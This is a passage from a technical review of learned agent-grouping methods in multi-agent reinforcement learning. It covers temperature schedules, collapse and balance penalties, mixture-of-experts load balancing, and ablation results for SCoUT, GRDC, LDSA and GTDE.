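If the temperature falls too fast, agents can get stuck in accidental groups. Two pursuers that happened to catch an evader together early on might stay grouped after better partners became available. Manenti and Alippi note that the softmax can saturate, which makes its gradients vanish. *Learning Multi-Modal Trajectory Policies for Data-Efficient Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes the same danger for experts that control a robot. Its remedy is to divide the scores by a learned temperature and then add random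 noise, so that training doesn't lock in the router's biased first choices.

SCoUT seems fairly safe from freezing accidental groups at the very start of training. Prototypes in random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly at right angles to any descriptor, with cosines of around ±0.125. The highest of eight cosines would typically be about 0.18. If the others are near zero, the agent's top probability is 0.13 at τ = 10 and only 0.30 at τ = 0.5. Accidental groups could freeze only after training had raised some of the cosines, which suggests that SCoUT could start with τ well below 10.

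The greater risk for SCoUT's schedule seems to be that the groups stay blurred for too long. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) describes gradients at high temperatures as very stable but uninformative. Agents may learn to play while the groups hardly affect them, then have to adjust to much sharper groups just before training ends.

Measurements such as entropy and the switching rate can help tell the two failures apart. Entropy measures how evenly an agent's weight is spread over the groups, and the switching rate is the share of agents that change group from one macro-step to the next.

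| Measurement | Frozen early | Blurred too long |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment entropy | Near zero while the team is still improving | Near its maximum late in training |
| Switching rate | Near zero even when the situation changes | High, with little relation to events |
| Size of the grouping gradient | Near zero, with occasional spikes | Small and steady |

Entropy can mislead because the temperature schedule lowers it even without any learning. With eight groups, the maximum entropy is 2.08. In an example where a matched agent's cosines never change, its entropy still falls from 2.07 at τ = 10 to 1.07 at τ = 1 and 0.12 at τ = 0.5. Calculating the entropy at a constant temperature of 1 throughout training would separate the effect of learning from that of the schedule.

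The result also depends on which scores go into the calculation. In PolyGLU, each neuron has a fixed preference among its four functions, plus an adjustment that depends on the input. At the end of training, the fixed preferences had almost maximum entropy, yet the actual choices were nearly deterministic. Someone who checked only the fixed preferences would have concluded that the neurons had not learned to favor any function.

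Noise inflates the switching rate. A matched agent with unchanging logits would draw a different group from one macro-step to the next 44 per cent of the time, so changes in the agent's most likely group are a better measure. A low rate isn't always a fault, since some tasks reward stable partnerships. Small gradients can still produce sizeable steps, because SCoUT uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's updates according to the recent size of its gradients. If the gradient is mostly noise, those steps will be too.

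### How much the choice of schedule matters

Vora and colleagues report no test that varies SCoUT's temperature schedule. Their sweep changed only the number of groups, M, and the length of a macro-step, K. But changing M also changes how sharp the groups are at a given temperature. For a matched agent with prototypes at right angles, the noise-free top probability passes one half after 77 per cent of training with four groups, 89 per cent with eight and 95 per cent with twenty. The poor results with four groups in Battle could therefore be partly due to the timing of the bias as well as the number of groups.

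Results from other systems don't show that annealing is always needed. Jang and colleagues found that a variety of schedules worked well, and they used a constant temperature of 1 to complete half-finished digits. Tilbury and colleagues found that annealing did worse than a constant temperature on most of their grid-world tasks, though their agents were choosing actions, not groups.

Two studies of expert routing changed the temperature only after training. *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think* (2025) adds Gumbel noise to the routing of trained language models. A little noise barely changes which experts the model uses, but too much makes its predictions worse. *E-MoE* (2026) instead removes the randomness from a text generator trained with randomly drawn experts. With the same weights, always taking the top-scoring expert raised perplexity, a measure of error, from 626 to 1,080 with one generation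 step and from 389 to 834 with two.

LDSA makes a similar switch after training, from random draws to the most likely subtask. The switch may not cause the same loss in LDSA, because a text generator has to represent many possible continuations, whereas a trained agent needs only one good action at a time. Still, the possibility of a loss is a reason to test a team under the kind of assignment it will use in practice.

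Testing SCoUT's schedule directly would be feasible at moderate scale. Vora and colleagues' sweep took about six hours per setting, so comparing four schedules with five training runs each would take about five days.

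## Keeping the groups from collapsing

Annealing sharpens whatever grouping the agents have learned, even if nearly all of them are in one group. This failure, called collapse, can start from a small difference between groups. A slightly better group attracts more agents, gets more training from them, and so attracts still more. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop in mixture-of-experts language models, where experts selected more often early in training get more updates and soon dominate.

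Suppose 20 agents choose between two subtask policies using a softmax of the policies' values. One policy's value starts 0.1 higher, and each agent that uses a policy raises that policy's value by 0.1 per training round. The leading policy's share of the agents is 52 per cent at first, 55 per cent after one round, 69 per cent after three and 99 per cent after six. Real policies improve more slowly as they get better, which weakens this feedback, but the neglected policy still gets little training to help it catch up.

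The loop applies most directly to LDSA, because each agent trains only the policy of the subtask it has chosen. SCoUT's groups have no policies of their own, but its grouping advantage tends to move agents towards groups with high predicted value. In GRDC, if all agents collapsed into one role, the limit on who can exchange messages would disappear.

Groups can also fail by becoming indistinguishable. In SCoUT, if all agents collapse into one group, every entry in the affinity matrix is 1. If each agent belongs equally to all M groups, every entry is 1/M. Either way, every recipient gets the same bias and every agent gets the same baseline, so the grouping is no longer useful.

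### SCoUT's balance penalty

To discourage collapse, SCoUT averages the agents' probabilities for each group and penalises the squared distance between these averages and 1/M, the share each group would have if all M groups were used equally. If every agent is assigned to the same group with probability 1, that group contributes (1 − 1/M)² and each of the M − 1 empty groups contributes (1/M)². The sum is 1 − 1/M, or 0.875 for eight groups. Vora and colleagues give this penalty a weight of 0.1 in the grouping objective.

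The penalty is zero when the agents divide cleanly into eight equal groups, but it is also zero when every agent belongs equally to all eight, because the average usage is the same. Entropy can distinguish the two cases. The entropy of the average usage measures how evenly the team uses the groups, while the average entropy per agent measures how widely individual agents' memberships are spread. The first minus the second is high only if the team uses many groups and each agent clearly prefers one.

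| Eight groups | Total collapse | No grouping | Clean partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance penalty | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of average usage | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Average entropy per agent | 0 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Difference between the entropies | 0 | 0 | 2.08 |
| SCoUT's balance and entropy terms, weighted | 0.088 | −0.021 | 0 |

A random but clean partition would also score 2.08, so the difference shows that groups exist, not that they help.

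The last row includes SCoUT's entropy term, which is minus the agents' average entropy with a weight of 0.01. Training minimises the total, so this term favours assignments spread across groups. Vora and colleagues include it to encourage exploration early in training, but they list a constant weight, so it has this effect throughout. Together, the squared-distance and entropy terms are lowest when there is no grouping at all. The effect is small, and the edge-utility term can outweigh it later in training. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) instead pairs the same squared distance with an entropy term that encourages decisive assignments.

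The balance penalty uses the probabilities at the current temperature, so its strength also depends on the annealing schedule. The next table reuses the example of eight prototypes at right angles, but with every agent in the team matching the same prototype. The slope in the table is the rate at which the unweighted penalty rises with the agents' score for the crowded group.

| Temperature | Penalty | Slope |
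|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.07 |

Early in training, the penalty barely responds when the groups collapse. Of the temperatures compared, it acts most strongly at 1, which SCoUT reaches only near the end of training. At 0.5, the penalty is almost twice as large as at 1, but its slope is a quarter as steep because nearly one-hot assignments are hard to change.

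If all the agents have the same descriptor, the penalty also changes all their scores in the same way. It can spread every agent's weight evenly over the groups, but only other parts of the objective can send different agents to different groups. Vora and colleagues report no test without the balance penalty, so its contribution to SCoUT's results is unknown.

### Entropy, decorrelation and pruning in GRDC

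GRDC also encourages agents to use the roles evenly, by rewarding high entropy in the average role usage. This reward has the same weakness as SCoUT's penalty, because the entropy is highest both when agents divide cleanly and evenly among the roles and when they are all undecided.

Balanced usage can also hide duplicate roles, since two identical prototypes would attract the same agents equally and look like two well-used roles. GRDC therefore adds a decorrelation penalty, which is the sum of the squared cosines between each prototype and every other one. The penalty is 90 for ten identical prototypes and zero for ten at right angles to one another. Because the cosines are squared, prototypes that point in opposite directions get the same penalty as identical ones, although they would attract very different agents.

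Separating the prototypes does not guarantee that agents in different roles will behave differently. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) argues similarly that experts in language models can have orthogonal outputs without necessarily being highly specialised.

GRDC also deletes any prototype whose share of the total role weight in a batch falls below a threshold. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this pruning reduced ten prototypes to five in Cooperative Navigation, where agents spread out over landmarks, and to six in Predator Prey, where they chase prey. The deleted prototypes in Cooperative Navigation lay close together, which Gao and colleagues interpret as redundancy. They may also have been close together because few agents used them, so they got little training. GRDC cannot restore a deleted prototype, so a role deleted because it was rare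 early in training cannot return if the agents need it later.

Gao and colleagues removed these measures one at a time in Predator Prey, then all at once. They report the drops as percentages, and the last column applies those percentages to the full method's mean reward of −1.33.

| Version of GRDC | Drop in performance | Implied mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | – | −1.33 |
| Without usage entropy | 30.1% | −1.73 |
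| Without decorrelation | 34.58% | −1.79 |
| Without pruning | 38.35% | −1.84 |
| Without all three | 68.42% | −2.24 |

MAPPO, the actor-critic method that GRDC builds on, scored −1.96 without any roles. Learned roles with none of these measures therefore seem to have done worse than no roles. The three separate drops add up to 103 per cent, more than the combined drop of 68 per cent, which suggests that the measures' effects partly overlap. The ranking of the three measures is less certain, because their drops differ little and the results come from four training runs on one task.

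GRDC's published loss formula does not match its stated aims. It adds the policy objective, the usage entropy and the decorrelation penalty, but training should raise the first two and lower the penalty. Minimising the sum would make the policy worse and the role usage less even, while maximising it would make the prototypes more alike. The ablation results suggest the code uses the intended signs, but anyone reimplementing GRDC from the formula needs to correct the signs in it.

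### Distance and switching penalties in LDSA

LDSA discourages similar subtasks by rewarding distance between their vectors, but it has no penalty for uneven group sizes. Since LDSA generates each subtask's policy from its vector, the reward also encourages different policies. Tanh limits each of the vectors' 64 coordinates to between -1 and 1, so no two vectors can be more than 16 apart, and training can't increase the reward indefinitely by making them longer.

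The switching penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an agent's subtask probabilities at one step and the next. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and 2.43 if an agent with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.04 swaps those of its most and least likely subtasks. The penalty can't prevent collapse, because agents that all stay in one subtask never incur it.

When Yang and colleagues removed both penalties on three StarCraft maps, LDSA did worse than QMIX, a standard method in which all agents share one network. Either penalty alone improved performance, and the distance penalty helped more. Yang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.001 for both after a search on one of the three maps, which may exaggerate the benefit on that map. Still, the LDSA and GRDC results both show that learned groups can do worse than no groups if nothing keeps them distinct.

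### Load balancing in language models

Much more evidence on balancing comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which a router assigns tokens (short pieces of text) to experts, rather than agents to groups. Without balancing, some experts may get too few tokens to learn much. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this problem from that of keeping the processors that hold the experts equally busy. A model may work best with uneven specialisation even though its hardware runs fastest with an even load. Groups of agents usually don't have this hardware constraint, so they may not need such strict balancing.

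The standard penalty comes from *Switch Transformers* (2021). For each expert, it multiplies the fraction of tokens sent there by the router's average probability for that expert. It then sums these products and multiplies by the number of experts. With eight experts, the result is 1 for even use and 8 for total collapse onto one expert. *Switch Transformers* tested penalty weights from 0.1 to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training.

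This penalty can also miss collapse. If the router gives all experts almost equal probabilities, the penalty is about 1 even when every token goes to the same expert by a tiny margin. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) notes that balanced routing does not even minimise the penalty. For example, the penalty is 0.93 if 60 per cent of tokens prefer expert 1 by 0.51 to 0.49 and the rest prefer expert 2 by 0.95 to 0.05. SCoUT's squared distance avoids this problem because it uses only average probabilities. Its only minimum is at equal average usage, as *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) shows for an equivalent penalty.

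An even load also doesn't show that the router has learned a useful division. In *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021), the Switch penalty reduced the imbalance from around 10 per cent to less than 0.4 per cent. But the router's average confidence was only about 0.55 to 0.60, and the researchers concluded that its choices were still essentially random.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to balance the load without a penalty. The router adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After each batch, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert received more tokens than average and rises by the same amount if it received fewer. No gradient passes through the bias, so it doesn't directly interfere with the main objective. In a model with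 3 billion parameters, the busiest expert's excess over an even load fell from 52 to 4 per cent, averaged over layers, and perplexity improved slightly, from 7.97 to 7.92.

*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the original bias rule failed to keep the load even. It fixes this by making each update proportional to the imbalance and limiting the size of the biases.

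A grouping method could add similar biases to its agents' logits, but it would have to average each group's usage over many steps. If 100 agents chose among ten groups at random, a group's size would typically differ from its average of ten by about three, so a bias updated at every step would mostly follow noise.

Other methods enforce balance directly. *BASE Layers* (2021) gives every expert the same number of tokens and finds the assignment with the highest total score under that rule. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds an overhead of 1 to 3 per cent compared with Switch. Applied to agents, the algorithm would rescale the weights so that every group has the same total, then rescale them so that each agent's weights sum to one, and repeat until both conditions hold. For four agents and two groups, this gives:

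| Agent | Group 1 before | Group 2 before | Group 1 after | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Total | 2.80 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Agent C now has more weight on group 2, although its own scores are higher for group 1. Subtracting 1.03 from every agent's logit for group 1 would give the same result. Sinkhorn therefore immediately finds the kind of correction that the bias method approaches over many batches.

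### Balance against specialisation

The amount of data a model balances over seems to matter more than the method it uses. Many training systems apply the penalty separately to small batches of a few text sequences, often on the same subject. A batch of computer code then has to use all the experts equally, so none can specialise in code. Qiu and colleagues compared this with balancing over a much larger, more varied batch in a model with 3.4 billion parameters.

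| Sequences balanced together | Penalty weight | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008 | 8.167 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 8.154 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 8.159 |
| 512 | 0.008 | 8.038 |

Balancing over 512 sequences improved perplexity about ten times as much as the best reduction in weight did, and the experts specialised much more clearly by subject. The gain seems to come from the variety of the data rather than the amount, because perplexity was almost as good, at 8.041, when Qiu and colleagues balanced over a small sample of tokens drawn at random from the whole batch.

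*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with text in eight languages. It compared the Switch penalty, the bias method, Sinkhorn and exact assignment, and all four worked well when they balanced over enough sequences. A model balanced this way can still be uneven on any one subject. Qwen3 balances over the whole batch (*Seeing but Not Thinking*, 2026). *TopoEP* (2026) found that in most layers of one Qwen3 model, a few experts carried several times the average load when the text was all mathematics or all code.

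The same distinction could matter for agents. Suppose a whole team should attack for half of a game and defend for the other half. Each role has half the usage over the game, but at any moment all the agents are in one role. SCoUT's penalty, as published, averages over the agents at one macro-step, so with two groups it would stay at its maximum of 0.5 throughout the game. GRDC averages usage over a whole batch, so its entropy term could allow this pattern if the batch covered both halves. None of the language-model studies tested groups of agents, but averaging SCoUT's penalty over more macro-steps would be easy to try.

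### When a task needs unequal groups

Averaging over more data doesn't help if the task needs groups of different sizes throughout. If a team works best with 70 per cent of its agents in one group and 30 per cent in the other, SCoUT's penalty for that division is still (0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.08.

The penalty distorts group sizes most when the task only weakly rewards the right sizes. Suppose the team loses c × (p − 0.7)² when the larger group's share is p. With SCoUT's weight of 0.1, the total loss is lowest at p = 0.67 if c is 1, but at p = 0.57 if c is 0.1.

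A team can also satisfy the penalty without moving any agent to another group. If 70 of 100 agents give group 1 a weight of 0.71 and group 2 a weight of 0.29, and the other 30 belong entirely to group 2, both groups have an average usage of one half. Each agent's most likely group is still correct, but the affinity between two members of the larger group falls from 1 to 0.59, and their affinity with agents in the smaller group rises from 0 to 0.29.

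Equal group sizes can be less restrictive when there are more groups than jobs. With ten groups, seven could do the larger job and three the smaller one at no penalty. This may suit communication groups, since 70 agents rarely all need to talk to each other. It would be wasteful for roles with separate policies, because seven policies would each have to learn the same job from a tenth of the agents.

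Unequal groups help on the StarCraft map where GoMARL's agents split into two decoys and four fighters. LDSA's agents learned the same tactic there. LDSA then keeps the dead decoys in a fixed subtask, which stops them from interfering with what the others learn. A strict balance penalty would work against both arrangements. Equal groups suit Pursuit better, because capturing any evader in open space takes four pursuers.

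Language-model experiments provide little evidence about unequal groups. Falke and colleagues gave their eight languages equal shares of the text so that balancing would not conflict with specialisation. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) found that extra losses to encourage specialisation hardly affected load balance, but that doesn't show what happens when the best division is uneven. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (2025) suggests that tokens near the boundary between experts may keep switching because the balance penalty and the main objective push them in opposite directions.

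### Pruning, size limits and weaker penalties

Pruning makes sense when the designer doesn't know how many groups the task needs and can start with too many. It removes unused groups without requiring the rest to be used equally, though GRDC combines it with an entropy term that favours equal use. Because deletion is permanent, it is safer to wait until a group has stayed unused through many varied situations. At a high temperature, pruning may remove nothing, because even a redundant group gets close to 1/M of the weight.

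Size limits are a better choice when the task or the equipment sets the size of a group, as when a radio channel can serve only five agents. It may be best to apply them after the groups have formed. *Improved Structural Discovery and Representation Learning of Multi-Agent Data* (Hobbs, Holbrook and colleagues, 2019) grouped the positions of professional footballers into ten roles. It learned the roles with soft assignments, and only then required each role to have exactly one player at any moment. The learned roles fitted the data better than those from an older method that applied the limit at every round of learning, and learning them took about a thousandth of the computation.

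Hobbs and colleagues also guarded against collapse without requiring groups of equal size. They modelled each role as an oval region of the pitch. Whenever a region became more than about twice as long as it was wide, measured by variance, the next update used round regions instead.

Strict limits during training can be harmful. Falke and colleagues found that limiting the number of tokens per expert prevented specialisation. Part of the harm came from discarding the tokens that exceeded the limit, whereas an agent whose first-choice group is full could join its second choice.

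A weaker balance penalty is the natural choice when group sizes are unknown and probably unequal, but collapse can return if the penalty is too weak. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest averaging usage over more varied data before reducing the penalty's weight. A designer who knows the right sizes can use them as the penalty's target instead of 1/M. With targets of 0.7 and 0.3, the division in the earlier example would incur no penalty. Another option is to penalise a group only when its usage falls below a minimum, such as 5 per cent, which would keep small groups from disappearing without making them grow.

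Relaxing a strict penalty partway through training may come too late to gain the full benefit. Qiu and colleagues switched one model from balancing over 2 sequences to balancing over 512 after a tenth of its training. Its final perplexity was 7.283, compared with 7.199 for a model that used 512 from the start and 7.383 for one that never switched. They attribute the remaining gap to routing that settles early. SCoUT's groups stay blurred for most of training, so its agents may have longer to recover from a penalty that was too strict at first.

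## How much learned groups improve performance

SCoUT's teams outperformed every rival that Vora and colleagues tested and did far worse without their groups, but arbitrary groups might have helped almost as much. Few studies have tested this possibility. The most complete comparison used GTDE's links instead of prototypes, and found that random links gave about two-thirds of the benefit of learned ones.

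### SCoUT in Battle

In Battle, two equal teams start in dense blocks on opposite sides of a grid. At each step an agent moves or attacks, and a kill takes about five hits. A game lasts up to 200 steps, and SCoUT's team wins if it has more survivors. Its opponent is always a team trained beforehand with independent deep Q-learning (IDQN), in which each agent learns separately and sends no messages. This opponent never adapts, so the results don't show how well SCoUT would perform against one that learned to exploit patterns in its play.

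SCoUT's main rival, ExpoComm, uses a fixed pattern of links instead of learned groups. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. It numbers the agents in random order and links each one to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead. With 100 agents, each has seven possible recipients, and information from any agent can reach all the others within about seven steps. In the version compared below, agents message their recipients in rotation. Vora and colleagues trained every method separately at each team size for up to 4 million steps and tested it with 20 random seeds.

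| Agents a side | SCoUT: games won | SCoUT: opponents eliminated | SCoUT: steps to eliminate half | ExpoComm: games won | ExpoComm: opponents eliminated | ExpoComm: steps to eliminate half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 95% | 24 | 0% | 11% | – |
| 64 | 100% | 98% | 24 | 95% | 94% | 59 |
| 81 | 100% | 99% | 27 | 96% | 72% | 100 |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 31 | 96.4% | 75% | 101 |

With 64 or more agents, the gap in win rate is small, since 95 and 100 per cent differ by one game in 20. SCoUT's speed advantage is clearer, because it eliminated half of the opposing team two to four times as fast. But the 20 seeds vary only the games, so they don't show how often a new training run would do as well.

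The weakest scores are hard to interpret. IDQN won no games at any size, although its opponent was also an IDQN team and an equally good copy should win about half the time. At three of the four sizes it eliminated no opponents, which suggests that it never learned to attack. CommFormer, which learns its communication links, also won no games, but it completed only about half of its planned training with 81 agents and a third with 100, despite having about four times as long as SCoUT. ExpoComm scored 95 per cent with 64 agents, so its 0 per cent with 20 also looks more like failed training than a limit of fixed links.

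SCoUT trains its policies with PPO, the algorithm that MAPPO extends to teams, while IDQN and ExpoComm learn the values of actions. Vora and colleagues did not test a PPO team without groups or messages in Battle, so part of SCoUT's lead there could come from PPO.

### Pursuit with and without groups

Pursuit is the only task that directly tests SCoUT without grouping. The table gives the average share of evaders caught within 500 steps. "Without message credit" means senders no longer learn from the predicted effect of removing their message.

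| Pursuers | SCoUT | Without grouping | Without message credit | ExpoComm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 57% | 72% | 86% |
| 40 | 93% | 10% | 18% | 58% |
| 60 | 89% | 14% | 28% | 62% |
| 80 | 90% | 37% | 29% | 72% |
| 100 | 88% | 41% | 58% | 69% |

Removing the groups lowered performance by between 37 and 83 percentage points, and the remaining system did worse than ExpoComm at every size. Catching every evader was harder, and even the full method did so in only 70 per cent of games with 20 pursuers and 50 per cent with 40, and almost never in larger games.

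These losses do not measure what grouping contributes by itself. With 40 pursuers, removing the groups lowered the share caught by 83 points, and removing message credit lowered it by 75. These losses add up to 158 points, but SCoUT with both parts caught only 93 per cent, so the two parts must depend on each other. A version without either would show how much grouping helps when message credit is absent, but Vora and colleagues did not test one.

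All three weaker versions did worst with 40 pursuers and better with 100, so the losses also don't follow a simple trend with team size. One reason may be that the larger games are more crowded, which makes pursuers more likely to surround an evader by chance. The largest game has one pursuer per 36 cells, and the smallest has one per 80.

### What removing the groups cannot show

Vora and colleagues state that removing the groups also disabled the critic that predicts one value per group. The agents therefore lost both the bias towards certain recipients and the pooled predictions against which they evaluate their actions. Either loss could explain the lower catch rates. Testing one version that uses groups only to choose recipients and another that uses them only in the critic could separate the two effects.

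The experiment also did not compare learned groups with random ones. If SCoUT grouped pursuers at random, its critic would still pool experience and predict the same number of values. Any advantage of learned groups over random ones would therefore come from choosing the right members.

Grouping agents by distance would be an even more demanding comparison. Pursuers have to stand next to an evader to catch it, so a rule that grouped the nearest pursuers might work well without any learning. Vora and colleagues observe that SCoUT's groups in Battle usually consist of nearby agents.

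### How many groups, and for how long

Vora and colleagues' sweep, described earlier, offers some indirect evidence. It covered 4 to 12 groups and macro-steps of 5 to 20 steps.

Performance in Battle depended sharply on the number of groups. Four groups did worst, while twelve usually did worse than the best settings but still earned positive returns. Vora and colleagues suggest that having too few groups makes communication less selective, while having too many splits up agents that should work together.

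In Pursuit with 40 pursuers, the next-best settings were six, four and twelve groups, with almost identical returns. Groups average ten pursuers when there are four of them and just over three when there are twelve, which is fewer than it takes to catch an evader in open space. SCoUT's groups therefore don't seem to need to match the teams that catch evaders.

Yet in this same game, removing the groups cut the catch rate from 93 to 10 per cent. A plausible explanation is that the agents need some grouping during training but the exact division matters little. We would expect this if much of the benefit came from the critic, but we can't confirm this from the sweep because changing the number of groups also changes the critic.

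### LDSA's gains and its random control

The 2022 evaluation of LDSA had more informative controls. Yang and colleagues trained it five times on each of 14 StarCraft scenarios, and its median win rate averaged about 7 percentage points higher than those of competing methods. The gain was at least 15 points on three maps that require varied tactics. On easy maps, LDSA did about as well as QMIX, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help on tasks that don't need separate subtasks.

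Yang and colleagues then used three of the maps to test two other explanations for LDSA's lead. A version of QMIX with about as many parameters as LDSA did no better than ordinary QMIX, so LDSA's size does not explain the lead. LDSA did far worse with random subtasks than with learned ones, which led them to conclude that the choice of subtask contributes most to its performance.

The random control drew a new subtask for every agent at every step, which makes it a weak comparison. With four subtasks, an agent would change policy at three steps out of four on average, and each policy would learn from a random mix of all the agents' experience, so none could specialise. The result shows that learned subtasks outperformed constant reshuffling, but not that they would outperform fixed random groups, in which each agent would keep one subtask throughout and could specialise in it.

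### GRDC's gains and its local graph

Gao and colleagues tested GRDC on nine maps from SMACv2, a newer StarCraft benchmark that randomises the units and their starting positions. GRDC had the highest win rate on eight of the maps, averaged over four training runs. The table shows the published win rates averaged over all nine maps.

| Method | Learned roles | Messages | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
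| GRDC | Yes | Yes | 47.2% |
| MASIA | No | Yes | 36.3% |
| TGCNet | No | Yes | 31.5% |
| MAPPO | No | No | 30.8% |
| T2MAC | No | Yes | 30.6% |
| SR-MARL | Yes | No | 19.9% |
| RODE | Yes | No | 8.1% |

MAPPO, which has no learned roles, beat two methods that do. It outperformed RODE on all nine maps and SR-MARL on eight. However, all methods used the same hyperparameters, which may have suited some better than others.

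GRDC's lead also varied by map. It was 12 to 16 points on the three maps with Protoss units, but at most 2.2 points on four of the other five maps it won. GRDC's results on those four maps had standard deviations of 5 to 10 points, so its lead there could be due to chance.

The clearest evidence about grouping comes from Predator Prey. When Gao and colleagues removed the local graph, so that each agent chose its role from its own history alone, GRDC did worse than MAPPO. In the published design, the graph affects actions only through the choice of role, so removing it tests fairly directly whether it matters who is grouped with whom. Like the tests without GRDC's balancing measures, the result suggests that agents can perform worse in poor groups than with no groups.

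Removing messages between agents with the same role cut performance by 29.3 per cent but left it above MAPPO's. This doesn't prove that roles help without communication, because an agent still needs its neighbours' encoded histories to choose a role, so its role carries information that MAPPO's agents lack. Gao and colleagues did not test random roles, or messages to all visible neighbours regardless of role. Either test would help separate the benefit of the groups from that of the extra information.

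### When other teams test learned roles

No independent team seems to have published a rerun of SCoUT, but several have rerun older role methods, with mixed results. RODE did poorly in tests by Gao and colleagues and in tests by Yang and colleagues, who removed its hand-written movement rules. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) also found that RODE failed to learn efficient policies. All three papers propose competing methods, so the teams had little reason to tune RODE carefully.

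The same 2025 paper gives stronger support for grouping in ACORM, a method that re-clusters agents into roles at every step. ACORM learned quickly at first, but without the repeated clustering its performance collapsed on nearly all maps. The paper didn't test a version with random clusters, so this result doesn't show whether the clusters had to be good ones.

*R3DM* found that its learned roles did better than plain QMIX on SMACv2. But when ten agents faced eleven opponents, neither R3DM nor the other grouping methods it tested, including GoMARL and ACORM, made much progress. *CORD* (2025) reports that its emphasis on diverse roles lowered performance on tasks that didn't need them, which fits LDSA's lack of improvement on easy maps. *CORD* also tested SOG, whose main strength in its original tests was coping with new team sizes. On a map with a complex mix of roles, SOG did well in training,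 but its performance fell more than any other method's when the team size changed.

Even correct groups may not help if the network can't make good use of them. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, gave agents in three-a-side StarCraft battles role labels instead of having them learn roles. A plain network won 48.0 per cent of games with the labels and 46.4 per cent without, a difference well within the variation between runs. A network that used the labels to decide which teammates to attend to won 79.4 per cent. Without labels it won 65.4 per cent, but that version also made all agents share one policy, so the labels added at most 14 points.

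Hong's study also shows the danger of relying on a few training runs, which is relevant to GRDC because its results come from four. After three runs, the units that deal most of the damage seemed to attend mainly to front-line teammates. With five runs, they attended mainly to support units, and Hong concluded that the earlier finding was due to the small sample.

### Random, fixed and learned groups

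The GTDE paper by Li and colleagues compares more kinds of grouping than any of the studies above. The table gives win rates in StarCraft battles with 20 units a side, averaged over five training runs, for different ways of choosing whose information the critic uses to judge each agent.

| Links between agents | Zerg | Terran | Protoss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 31.3% | 17.6% | 29.9% |
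| Random | 46.4% | 43.5% | 32.8% | 40.9% |
| Fixed | 49.3% | 42.2% | 32.5% | 41.3% |
| Learned | 53.4% | 48.4% | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| All agents linked | 50.3% | 46.5% | 39.1% | 45.3% |

Random links added 11 points on average, and learning which agents to link added another 6. Some of the 11 points may come from the extra network that combines the linked agents' information. Linking all the agents did nearly as well as learning which ones to link.

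Learned links had a much larger advantage in direct matches. In Battle with 64 agents a side, GTDE's learned version beat its random version in 91.8 per cent of games and its fixed version in 97.2 per cent. A small advantage can lead to a lopsided score in such matches, because each agent a team loses leaves the rest more outnumbered.

*SIGMA* (Li, 2027) found the same order in StarCraft battles where agents receive noisy observations. Groups of agents with similar observations did best, random groups of the same sizes came next, and a single group of all agents did worst. But the main results come from one training run per setting. On one map, SIGMA's win rate rose from 91.9 to 94.4 per cent when the noise doubled, so differences of a few points mean little.

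Learned links can also perform worse than fixed ones. In ExpoComm's original tests, which averaged five training runs, its fixed pattern generally outperformed CommFormer's learned links in large grid games. The arrangement of the links also mattered. When Li and colleagues replaced ExpoComm's pattern with random links, performance fell on most of six infrastructure-maintenance tasks, although random links came first on one by half a point.

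GTDE is probably the best comparison for SCoUT's critic, because both methods use groups to judge actions during training and discard the groups afterwards. If random groups provide a similar share of the gains in SCoUT, they would recover much of what it lost in Pursuit when grouping was removed. But SCoUT also uses its groups to choose who receives messages, and random groups would encourage pursuers to message teammates on the far side of the map. Learned groups could therefore matter more for SCoUT's messages than for its critic.

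## How far learned groups can be predicted and read

To judge whether a team's groups are predictable, an overseer needs to know four things that the team's win rate doesn't measure: whether training the team again would produce the same groups, whether the groups stay stable during a game, whether a person can tell what each group is for, and whether an agent's group helps predict what it will do in new conditions. Groups can meet some of these conditions and not others. They might come out the same in every training run and still make no sense to a person, or have an obvious purpose in one game and break up in the next.

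### Why group numbers carry no meaning

Suppose someone swaps SCoUT's prototypes 3 and 7, along with the parts of its critics that refer to those groups. Every agent in group 3 is now in group 7 and vice versa, but nothing else changes. Each affinity is a sum over all the groups, so reordering them doesn't change it, and the agents favour the same recipients as before. The baselines and the balance penalty also stay the same.

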